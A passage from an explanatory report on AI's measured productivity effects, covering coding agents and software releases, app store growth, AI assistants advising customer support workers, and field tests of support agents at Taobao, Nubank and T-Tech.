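All these percentages are averages of individual gains, so they don't measure the change in total output, which depends mostly on the most active people. In a separate analysis, Demirer and colleagues divided developers into ten equal groups by their earlier output and estimated the effect of synchronous agents in each. They grouped developers separately for each measure, so the most active tenth by commits and the most active tenth by releases aren't exactly the same people.

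| Measure | Least active tenth | Fifth tenth, near the middle | Most active tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +13,109% | +220% | −3% |
| Commits | +1,285% | +91% | +12% |
| Pull requests | +262% | +86% | +9% |
| Projects worked on | +82% | +23% | +7% |
| Releases | +59% | +35% | −1% |

The largest gains came from people who had been writing very little code. Among the most active tenth, commits rose by only 12% and releases did not measurably change. This group produces far more than a tenth of all output, so total releases probably rose by well under 20%.

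The researchers say that gains shrink between written code and released software for developers at every level of activity. This is clear for developers near the middle, but much less so for the most active, whose gains were small to begin with. Those small gains are also easier to reconcile with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced maintainers down.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the fading with a weak-link model, in which the least productive step limits the whole chain. At each stage, people add their own work to what the previous stage produced, such as deciding which code belongs together, reviewing it or testing it. AI can multiply the code that arrives, but if people do no more of their own work, only part of the gain reaches the next stage.

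How much of the extra code becomes released software depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. At very high values, either can replace the other almost completely. Below 1, increasing only one input eventually stops raising output. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so if review became 10% more expensive relative to code, a team would reduce its use of review relative to code by only about 2.5%.

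A simplified example with one stage shows what this means. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from the study. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort spent turning it into a product, and *Y* the output:

*Y* = (0.5 · *X*^−3 + 0.5 · *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. At the start, *X* and *H* are both 1, so *Y* is also 1. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output becomes:

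(0.5 · 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times the code raises it by 26%. Unlimited code adds hardly more, because the first term is already close to zero. Output approaches a limit of 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26 times its starting level, and that limit depends entirely on human effort.

The ceiling changes if people spend their time differently. Suppose AI writes ten times as much code and developers use the hours they save to raise *H* from 1 to 1.5. Output is then about 1.89, a gain of 89% instead of 26%. In Eastwood's article, Demirer recommends a similar shift to smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software, and suggests using AI to reduce the bureaucracy around approvals. These ideas follow from the model, but the study didn't test them.

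The full model has five steps between lines of code and releases, and gives incoming work a weight of 0.75 at each step instead of 0.5. If AI multiplies lines of code by *A* and does nothing else, the factor *G* by which releases rise is given by:

*G*^−3 = 1 − 0.75^5 · (1 − *A*^−3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts a 9.1% rise in releases from that increase, and the measured rise was 10.2%. Even with unlimited code, the formula predicts a rise of only 9.4%, so autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain that extra code could bring. Agents raised releases by 20%, so the researchers infer that agents must also help at later stages, for example by preparing whole pull requests. The researchers expect the gap between growth in code and growth in releases to narrow if future tools take over more of the remaining work.

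Human work plausibly limits output, and the company where pull requests outgrew the number of reviewers is a good example. The elasticity of 0.25 is much less certain. Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity and the weight to fit their autocomplete results, and they call the exercise suggestive. They also assume that every stage works the same way and that people don't shift their effort between stages. The maximum gain is very sensitive to the elasticity. In the one-stage example, raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the maximum gain from 26% to 100%.

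Docker adopters' gains also shrink, from 183% more lines to 23% more commits and 12% more releases. Putting their increase in lines into the formula gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the measured 12%. Docker doesn't write code, so the same pattern could arise whenever developers enter a busy period. In that case, 0.25 would be weak evidence of how well AI and people can replace each other.

A June 2026 post on the computing blog Muratbuffalo applies Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process speeds up when part of it gets faster, to the same results. The post finds that the results look as if AI can speed up about 35% of the work. If the other 65% takes as long as before, even instant coding would raise releases by only about half (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). This limit is far higher than 9.4%, mainly because the calculation includes agents' help at later stages. Neither figure is a reliable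 forecast of what better agents could do.

### Public projects and Python packages

If agents raised the output of many individual developers, totals across GitHub should also have grown. Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of public commits by early 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that merged pull requests and new projects both followed a fairly straight upward trend from 2019 to 2024, then rose clearly above it from early 2025. Pull requests rose further above their trend than new projects did, which fits the pattern of smaller gains at later stages. But many people create projects just to try out a coding tool, so the number of new projects isn't a good measure of useful software.

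Python packages, which other programmers install and build on, offer an independent check. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) examined PyPI, the central site where developers publish these packages, and found no general surge in new ones by early 2026. An April update reported that developers had published more than 25,000 new packages in March, nearly double the March 2025 figure. Spam had caused earlier spikes on the site, but if this increase reflects real software, it came after the year Altman named.

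Gallagher and Dimmendaal also counted how often developers updated the 15,000 most downloaded packages. Popular packages about AI had 21 to 26 releases in their first year, against about 10 for other popular packages. They suggest that people who build AI tools may be better at using them, or that investors are paying for more work on AI. The first-year counts mostly come from before agents were common, so they can't show how much agents contributed. Packages still received fewer updates as they aged, much as they had before ChatGPT.

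### New apps and their users

To find out whether people used the additional software, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

The increase was clearest in Apple's store, which gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but the rise began in 2024, before agents were widespread. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

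Other counts also show a rise in new apps in Apple's store in 2025. Appfigures, in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), put the number at 557,000, up from 448,000 in 2024. The Information reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower of nearly 600,000, a rise of 30%, followed by an 84% year-over-year rise in the first quarter of 2026. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* cautions that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and has to extrapolate.

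The new apps didn't bring a matching rise in use. For each month's new apps, Demirer and colleagues added up all the ratings or downloads they received in their first three months. They used ratings for Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads. The totals were roughly flat on Apple's store and Google Play between 2024 and 2025, and continued an earlier decline on Chrome. (The paper says that use did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, but its usage charts cover only these three.)

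Similarly, downloads across the whole App Store rose by only 3% in 2025 (TechSpot, 2026). In the first half of 2026, they rose by 2% while the number of new apps doubled (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). These totals include established apps, so they can't show how many people used the new ones.

A larger share of new apps attracts few users. During 2025, the share of Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Google Play had a smaller increase on a separate measure.

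Demirer and colleagues can't separate two explanations for the flat usage. First, the additional apps may be worse. AI makes an app easier to write and publish, but someone still has to test it, polish it and find out what users want. Second, people have limited time and attention, and search results and recommendations can display only so many apps. Twice as many new apps may therefore compete for the same users, even if they are just as good. Both explanations could be true, and users may also need more than three months to find a good app.

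The evidence doesn't rule out better matches between apps and users, although the researchers say it does. Suppose a store goes from 100 new apps a month, of which 21% reach 10 ratings, to 200, of which 14% do. The success rate falls by a third, but the number of apps that reach 10 ratings rises from 21 to 28. If each of these serves a smaller group better than the old apps did, users benefit even though total use stays flat.

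Such totals can also miss the value of some new apps. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent five weeks using AI tools to build a news reader, which has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. Only some users rate an app, so an app like this might not reach 10 ratings in three months. But Pérez has the news reader he had long wanted, and a few hundred other people may find it useful.

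### Private code and company software

Altman's forecast was about companies, but the GitHub measures cover only public code and so miss much of companies' software. Demirer and colleagues calculate from internal GitHub records for November 2025 that their method finds only 24% of the people using asynchronous agents, because the rest use them solely in private projects. Among the users it does find, 73% of agent activity is public. The study therefore describes those users' work fairly well, but it may not describe developers whose employers keep all their code private.

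Company developers might gain more or less from the same tools than developers of public projects do. Teams that publish updates continuously may get extra code to users sooner. But a bank may require security checks and approvals that a small public project doesn't, and AI may do little to speed those up. App store data can't replace company data because it leaves out the internal systems that many developers are paid to build.

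The study also does not measure quality directly. It would show no gain if an agent gave each release more useful features or fewer faults without increasing the number of releases, and it would count frequent but trivial updates as higher output. Ratings and downloads give some idea of whether people want an app, but not of how reliable it is or how much time it saves them.

Finally, adoption was voluntary. The researchers' checks make it unlikely that selection effects explain all of the rise in commits, but the smaller rise in releases is harder to defend. Demirer and colleagues also relied on confidential data from Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so other researchers can't fully repeat the analysis without access to it. At least one member of the team has disclosed outside relationships that may be relevant to the research, though neither this nor the use of Microsoft's data is evidence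 of bias.

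## AI that advises customer support workers

Companies used AI to advise their support workers years before they let agents handle whole chats. Most studies of these assistants found that newer and less skilled workers gained the most. These studies are good evidence of what happens when a human decides whether to use the AI's suggestions, but they reveal little about agents that answer customers alone.

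### A software company's rollout in 2020 and 2021

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells software to small American businesses. An economics journal published the study in 2025, but the company introduced the AI tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT.

Most of the workers were in the Philippines. They answered technical questions in chats that typically took about 40 minutes. The assistant's maker built it on one of OpenAI's GPT models and trained it further on the company's past chats, which were labeled with how long each one took, whether it solved the problem, and whether the worker was a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The suggestions were visible only to the worker, who could send,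 edit or ignore them.

The company couldn't give everyone access at once. Each worker needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of licences. The 1,636 workers who got access received it at different times, so the researchers could use a difference-in-differences design.

Access to the AI raised issues resolved per hour by 0.30, from 1.97, or 15%. A simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for individual workers and their experience gives 24%, partly because the workers who got access were already more productive.

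Chats became 8.5% shorter, which alone would let a worker handle about 9% more of them (1/0.915 ≈ 1.09). But workers handled about 15% more chats per hour, so they probably also handled more chats at once. The share of chats that solved the problem rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could easily be chance, and customer satisfaction didn't change. Customers wrote in a friendlier tone and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often.

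Managers chose who attended each training session, so they might have favoured workers who were about to improve. Two checks reduce this concern. In August 2020 the company ran a small randomized pilot, and the 22 workers who got access improved about as much as those in the main rollout. The researchers couldn't identify the pilot's control group, so they compared these workers with other colleagues. The second check used the date each worker's team started using the AI, instead of the date the worker did, and the estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 issues per hour.

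Less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers on a combination of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour with the assistant. The top fifth resolved no more issues per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New workers with the assistant reached 2.5 issues per hour after two months, a level that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

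### Whether the assistant spread the best workers' habits

The researchers think the assistant learned what the best workers do and passed it on to the rest. For instance, top workers often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but avoids time spent on the wrong one. When the assistant suggests such a question, a novice can ask it without having learned the habit. The best workers gain little because the assistant mostly suggests what they already do.

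Workers who followed the AI's suggestions more closely gained more from them. The fifth of workers who followed them least in their first month gained 10% in issues resolved per hour, while the fifth who followed them most gained close to 25%. This is consistent with the suggestions raising output, but the difference may partly be a selection effect, because workers chose how often to follow them.

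Software outages are a better test of whether workers learned anything from the assistant. During outages, workers who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months finished chats faster. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely showed this improvement, which suggests that they had learned from them. However, outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and the data for these periods cover only the length of chats, not whether workers solved the customer's problem.

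Weaker workers also began to write more like the best ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. This is weaker evidence of learning, because workers who send the same assistant's suggestions will sound more alike even if they have learned nothing.

The assistant also helped more with unfamiliar problems. After adjusting for how common a problem was overall, the researchers found that chats became 15% shorter for the problems a worker had met least often and 10% shorter for those they had met most often. Access to knowledge the worker lacked would explain this difference, whereas faster typing would not.

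A study of telephone support suggests that AI can pass on knowledge without writing any replies. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a European financial company whose trainers had based their feedback on three calls per worker. In 2023, the company gave trainers in two of its five teams an AI analysis of every call. Calls in those teams became about 10% shorter, with a 17% reduction for newer workers and 7% for more experienced ones. The newer workers put customers on hold less while they looked for help. Only two teams used the system, so other changes in those teams could have affected the result. The study supports the idea that newer workers gain by filling gaps in their knowledge, but does not specifically support the idea that they copy the best workers.

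### Alibaba's experiment with suggestions

Alibaba, which owns Taobao, tested a similar assistant in a randomized trial from 23 January to 19 February 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of the 5,940 support workers in the trial, all with less than a year's experience, 2,895 were randomly chosen to have access to the assistant. The workers handled returns, refunds and other order problems that a simple chatbot had failed to solve. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore.

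Access to the AI cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem, about 36 seconds on average, by 7.9%, or about 3 seconds. Whole chats averaged nearly eight minutes and became only 1.1% shorter, a saving of about 5 seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The rate at which customers contacted support again within three days, normally 38%, didn't change.

Part of the reason for these small effects is that workers used a suggestion in only 29% of their chats on an average day. To estimate the effect of using the assistant, rather than just having access to it, the researchers in effect divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access produced:

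−0.082 / 0.254 ≈ −0.323

The first number is the change in identification time in log points, and the second is the increase in the share of chats with a suggestion. Since *e*^−0.323 ≈ 0.72, using the assistant in every chat would cut identification time by about 28%. This calculation assumes access has no effect on workers who ignore the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant effect on workers who never used them.

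By the same method, whole chats were only 4.1% shorter. Much of each chat was spent on work that the assistant couldn't do, such as contacting a seller or getting a solution approved. The assistant also didn't change what workers were allowed to offer customers, which probably explains why just as many customers came back.

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, by Zhang and Narayandas, describes an experiment at another company that found a similar limit. Its data run from December 2020 to November 2021, so the tool is also old. The company gave 138 support workers access to suggested replies on different dates. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers with the suggestions replied 22% faster and customers' mood improved. Mood barely improved in chats about repeat complaints, such as recurring delivery problems, because better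 replies didn't fix the underlying problem.

Newer workers gained more in this experiment too. The model predicts that a brand-new worker would reply 70% faster, but this is an estimate for a hypothetical person. Workers below and above the median experience of 190 days both replied faster, and the newer group improved more.

### The lowest- and highest-rated workers at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. The table shows the estimated effects of access for each fifth.

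| Fifth, by earlier rating | Chats with a suggestion used | Chat duration | Customer rating | Retrial rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Second | 25% | −1.6% (not significant) | +0.19 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Middle | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Fourth | 18% | +0.3% (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.3 (not significant) |
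| Highest | 18% | +1.3% (not significant) | −0.28 | +0.9 |

All five groups identified problems faster, but only the lowest and middle fifths had significantly shorter chats. The researchers think the lowest-rated workers had more trouble diagnosing problems and managing chats, so the assistant could help them more. The highest-rated workers already did both well.

The highest-rated workers' chats didn't become significantly longer, but their replies became slower. Ni and colleagues attribute the slower replies to multitasking, since workers typically had two or three chats open at once. When the highest-rated workers used suggestions, they spent about 27% more time away from each chat answering other customers, although this estimate is weakly significant (*p* < 0.10). Their replies took 9% longer, mostly after they had proposed a solution, and the share of customers who came back within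 ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Some customers had probably given up waiting. These estimates are for a worker who uses suggestions in every chat. At the highest-rated workers' actual rate of 18%, the changes would be about a fifth as large.

The researchers found little support for other explanations. The highest-rated workers dealt with similar problems to other workers and received suggestions that matched those problems about as often. They had no more chats open than equally rated workers without the assistant. They also used the suggestions less than the lowest-rated workers, which counts against the idea Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised that top workers come to rely on them too much.

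However, much of the pattern in the table could be luck. Workers received only about 37 ratings each in the four weeks before the trial, and individual ratings vary so much that chance could easily move a worker's average by 0.3. So some of the highest-rated workers had simply had a good month, and some of the lowest-rated a bad one. Their ratings would have moved back towards the average anyway.

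Comparing each fifth with equally rated workers who lacked the assistant would remove this effect. But the regression that Ni and colleagues describe has no separate trend for each fifth, so it seems to compare each one with workers in general. Among the lowest-rated workers with access, ratings rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. The assistant's estimated effect on their ratings is 0.81, which leaves none of the rise to be explained by ordinary recovery.

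The same problem could affect the evidence on multitasking, because workers tend to get better ratings when they spend less time away from a chat. The trial's average effects are reliable, but the differences between fifths are probably exaggerated, and the harm to the highest-rated workers may not be real. This objection applies less to the software company's results, because even its top third of workers kept improving after they got access.

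### Why these results don't carry over to agents

In May 2024, Taobao began using an AI agent that answers customers itself, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. The results for assistants can't show how well such an agent works, because support workers chose which suggestions reached customers. At the software company, workers followed only 38% of suggestions, and the studies don't measure what would have happened if customers had received the rest. The company's assistant also made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, so workers answered without its help. An agent would have to answer those chats anyway or escalate them.

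An assistant saves a little time in many chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours. An agent saves all of a worker's time in the chats it resolves, but it can create extra work in the others. Suppose 100 chats take a support worker 10 minutes each. If an agent resolves 30 of them, it saves 300 minutes. If the other 70 each take 2 minutes longer because the customer arrives annoyed and has to explain the problem again, the saving falls to 160 minutes. If they each take a little over 4 minutes longer, the agent saves no time overall.

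A failed chatbot conversation can also change how customers react to the human who takes over. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, customers whose chatbot conversation had failed suspected they were still talking to a chatbot if the support worker replied too quickly. Slower replies improved their mood. Fast replies, which count as a gain in most of these studies, can therefore be a drawback after an escalation.

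The finding that weaker workers gain most may not hold once AI takes over part of the job. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a sales experiment with 40 workers and 3,144 customers, in which an AI chatbot handled the first part of the conversation and filtered out uninterested customers. Skilled workers gained most, while less skilled workers took longer because the remaining customers were harder to deal with. An AI agent that resolves the easy support chats would similarly leave workers with the harder ones.

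The age of the tools also makes prediction harder. The software company's assistant used a model from 2020 or 2021, and models had improved greatly by 2025. An agent built on a newer model might give better answers than many of the workers in these studies, but only a test in which the agent itself answers customers can show that.

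## An AI agent handling customer chats at Taobao

Alibaba ran such a test at Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that using an agent made chats slightly shorter overall and did not significantly change customer ratings or the retrial rate. However, customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chats that the agent could take, and the agent finished only about 2% of all chats without human help.

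The paper came out in May 2026, but the agent dates from mid-2024 and is older than the systems companies were using in late 2025. A newer agent would probably finish more chats. The study is still valuable because it follows what happened to customers after the agent failed and a human stepped in. Four of its five authors work at universities and the fifth works at Alibaba.

### How the agent and its supervisors worked

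As in Alibaba's earlier trial of an assistant, a simple chatbot answered customers first, and support workers took the chats it couldn't resolve. Taobao had about 38,000 support workers, all remote and doing gig work. With the agent, Taobao sorted the unresolved chats into eligible and ineligible ones. Eligible chats were about standard problems that the agent could in principle solve by itself. Ineligible chats went to a support worker as before.

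The agent used a language model to infer the likely problem from the customer's order and earlier chats, ask questions to clarify it, and propose a solution. The solutions came from the same standard procedures that support workers followed, so the agent presumably couldn't offer customers anything more than the workers could.

Taobao assigned each eligible chat to a support worker, who supervised the agent while handling other chats and was responsible for the outcome. Workers couldn't watch every message, so two algorithms also monitored the chats. One checked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted who they were dealing with, and triggered an "emotional escalation." The other checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, such as a new problem, and triggered a "technical escalation." A worker could also take over without an alert. After any takeover, the worker finished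 the chat.

In one chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent asked about the wrong problem, then replied that the refund had gone through and nothing was wrong. A support worker took over in the fourth round of messages, found that the customer hadn't claimed back a service fee, and refunded the rest.

Taobao paid its support workers per chat. It paid them for eligible chats whether the AI agent or the worker had done the work. For ineligible chats, it multiplied the pay by a bonus based on service quality. Wang and colleagues mention no such bonus for eligible chats, so workers may have had less to gain from handling one well after taking over from the agent.

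### Results for eligible and ineligible chats

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the agent and 345 to handle every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, with the two weeks before the experiment as the baseline. Their data cover 680,676 chats, including the comparison group's chats and those from the two baseline weeks. The agent handled only 11,507 of them.

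| Chats | Share of all chats | Chat duration | Retrial rate (percentage points) | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3.2% | +0.3 (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Eligible | 5.8% | −16.8% | +2.3 (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Ineligible | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.091 |

Chats lasted 7.7 minutes on average, so the overall saving was only about 15 seconds per chat. (The durations in the table are coefficients in log points, which Wang and colleagues read directly as percentages. The exact reduction for eligible chats is 15.5%, and the other two figures barely change.)

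The fall in ratings for eligible chats is well supported. The study chose at random which workers had the agent, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about −0.64 to −0.19. But customers rated only about 17% of all chats, so we know little about how the other customers felt.

It is less clear whether the agent solved customers' problems as well as support workers did. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had little effect on the retrial rate, which counts customers who came back within seven days and was 43% across all chats. But the confidence interval for the change in eligible chats runs from about −0.6 to +5.2 percentage points, so a noticeable increase is possible. An analysis using hourly instead of daily data found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points for eligible chats. The agent may therefore have left slightly more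 customers with an unsolved problem.

### Why the support workers' other chats improved

The agent never answered ineligible chats, yet these became slightly faster and received better ratings when the worker had an agent to supervise. Because they were so common, they account for nearly two thirds of the overall time saving:

- eligible chats: 0.058 × 16.8% ≈ 1.0%
- ineligible chats: 0.942 × 1.8% ≈ 1.7%

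The same calculation for ratings gives a loss of about 0.02 points from eligible chats and a gain of about 0.09 from ineligible ones, which is why the overall rating didn't fall.

Wang and colleagues think workers could pay more attention to ineligible chats because the agent took over some of their other work. Workers with the agent had as many chats open as before, but while handling an ineligible chat, they switched away from it 0.15 fewer times on average and spent 6 seconds less on other things.

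Workers normally spent 213 seconds of each chat away from it. If eligible chats took up 5.8% of that time, or about 12 seconds, the agent could plausibly have freed about half of that by finishing some of those chats and handling the start of others. Ineligible chats became about 8 seconds shorter, so six seconds of extra attention could explain most of the gain in speed.

The higher ratings are harder to explain, since 6 seconds is very little in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Pay may also have contributed. If treated workers could earn a quality bonus only on ineligible chats, they had a reason to put more effort into them, even if they saved no time. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the same pay rule applied to the comparison group, so we can't tell how much this mattered. The rating gain is also smaller in the hourly analysis, at 0.058 points.

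### How many chats the agent finished alone

To study escalations, Wang and colleagues analysed 11,069 of the chats that the agent had started. It finished 3,874 of them, or 35%, without a human taking over. Eligible chats made up 5.8% of the total, so the share of all chats that the agent finished alone was:

0.058 × 0.35 ≈ 0.02

Out of 1,000 chats, about 58 were eligible. The agent finished about 20 of them, which is 35% of eligible chats but only 2% of all chats, and support workers took over the other 38. Taobao's support workers handled up to a million chats a day during big sales, so 2% could still mean 20,000 chats a day. But that share is far too small to replace much of the workforce. A company could truthfully advertise the 35% and leave out the 2%, so when companies claim that agents have replaced support staff, there is good reason to check whether their percentages cover all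 chats or only eligible ones.

Based on the breakdown of chats by topic, the agent finished about 46% of its payment chats alone but only about 8% of its chats about after-sales problems. Payment made up about 7% of all Taobao chats during the experiment, while after-sales problems, the most common kind, made up 47%. Labelling more chats as eligible therefore wouldn't have increased the agent's share of chats much unless the agent also got much better at after-sales problems.

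### What happened after each kind of escalation

Wang and colleagues compared each chat that the agent had started with a similar one that a support worker from the comparison group handled alone. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's earlier results. The table gives the differences from these human-only chats, with durations converted from log points.

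| Outcome | Share of the agent's chats | Chat duration | Retrial rate (percentage points) | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Takeover on the worker's initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 (*p* < 0.10) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.86 |

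Wang and colleagues describe chats without escalation as 64.6% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.646 converts to a reduction of 48%.

After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a support worker had helped them from the start, and they were no more likely to come back. The agent was meant to speed up chats, but its failed attempts mainly made them longer. This happened often, since technical escalations were the most common outcome.

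Emotional escalations had the worst results on all three measures. When workers took over on their own initiative, ratings also fell, but by less, and there is weak evidence that fewer customers had to contact Taobao again.

The most surprising result is the drop of 0.86 points when the agent finished a chat alone. These customers got an answer in about half the usual time and came back no more often than others, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the agent communicated rather than its solutions. This is plausible, but some customers may have given up on their problem, and the retrial rate doesn't count them.

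Chats without escalation also lowered the average rating the most. Multiplying each rating change in the table by its share of chats gives a total fall of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 in the randomized comparison. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats without escalation, and less than a fifth from emotional escalations. Handling escalated chats better would help some very unhappy customers, but to reverse most of the fall, Taobao would also need an agent that customers like better in chats that don't escalate.

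### Why matching can mislead here

The comparisons between kinds of escalation are much weaker evidence than the main results, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the agent but didn't randomize which chats escalated. Matching makes the chats similar at the start, but it can't identify customers in the comparison group who would have triggered an escalation later.

Suppose 10 out of 100 customers get angry whoever answers them. They give a rating of 2, and the other 90 give a 4, for an average of 3.8. If the agent serves 100 such customers exactly as well as a support worker would, its 10 angry customers give ratings 1.8 points below the average for human-only chats, even though the agent did no harm. Part of the 0.93-point drop after emotional escalations probably comes from this effect.

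For chats without escalation, the bias instead favors the agent, because its smoothest chats are compared with human-only chats that include some difficult ones. The agent's true time saving is therefore probably smaller than 48%, and its true effect on ratings may be even worse than −0.86.

Angry customers may also be more likely to leave a rating. Customers rated 23% of chats in the emotional group and its matched chats, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three groups. If the additional ratings came mainly from angry customers, the measured drop overstates how dissatisfied the whole group was.

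### Why late takeovers failed

Emotional escalations tended to happen late in a chat, when the customer was already frustrated. Judging by the reported averages, the agent and customer had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages by then, compared with three or four before the other two kinds of takeover.

Wang and colleagues also think that workers tried less hard after an emotional escalation. They measured what workers did after taking over a chat, and used a language model to score the workers' messages. The model's scores matched those of human annotators in at least 92% of the cases they checked.

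| After the takeover | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Worker's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Average reply time | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Quality of solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |
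| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

The researchers explain this pattern with learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up because effort seems pointless. In their account, workers saw an angry customer, expected a bad rating whatever they did, and put less effort into the chat. The workers were as empathetic as in other chats but less likely to take the initiative or offer a specific solution.

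The evidence that workers reduced their effort is weaker than it looks. The biggest difference in the table, the worker's share of rounds, is mainly due to the agent having already used so many rounds. The number of messages fell by only about 11%, and the difference in reply time between emotional and technical escalations could easily be chance. Workers may also have had fewer useful solutions to offer because the agent had already tried the obvious ones, or angry customers may have left before workers could offer any.

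Technical escalations and worker-initiated takeovers happened earlier and went better, so Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential. The data fit that conclusion, but the experiment didn't vary the timing. Workers may have chosen to take over chats they thought they could resolve, and a request the agent can't handle is a different problem from an angry customer. A direct test would randomly alert workers at different times, for example some after the second round of messages and others after the sixth.

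An algorithm that detects frustration sooner could prevent some late takeovers, but it would also escalate some chats that the agent could have finished. A company could instead assign some workers only to supervision, so that they notice trouble earlier. These workers would spend their days with customers the agent had annoyed, and might become less familiar with ordinary support work. The company might also lose the improvement in ineligible chats. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who co-wrote the study, told the Tuck School of Business that such specialists should get additional training, incentives and recognition.

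### Field tests from 2025 and later

No independent team seems to have published results from a field experiment that tested a support agent in 2025 or later. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes large randomized trials at an online retailer, some of them in customer service, but they took place in 2023 and 2024. The more recent results come from companies that tested their own agents.

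Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users, tested agents for five kinds of support. One version used GPT-5, so at least some of the testing took place after OpenAI released that model in August 2025. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) measured satisfaction with a net promoter score, which is based on how willing customers are to recommend the company after a support chat. For questions about bank card delivery, the score rose by 37 points compared with the first version of the agent, which could only search help documents and transfer customers to a human. Later versions could also track a card and order a replacement.

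All five Nubank agents still scored lower than the bank's expert support workers. The gap was only 1 point for managing cards but 24 points for customers with overdue debts. These gaps may understate how much customers prefer humans, because Nubank's agents hand the chats they can't resolve to support workers, who therefore probably had harder chats.

The technology company T-Tech ran a randomized test of an agent that answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, built it on a language model from 2026, so the test is much more recent than Taobao's. They compared it with an older bot over eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group:

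| Measure | Older bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a support worker | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

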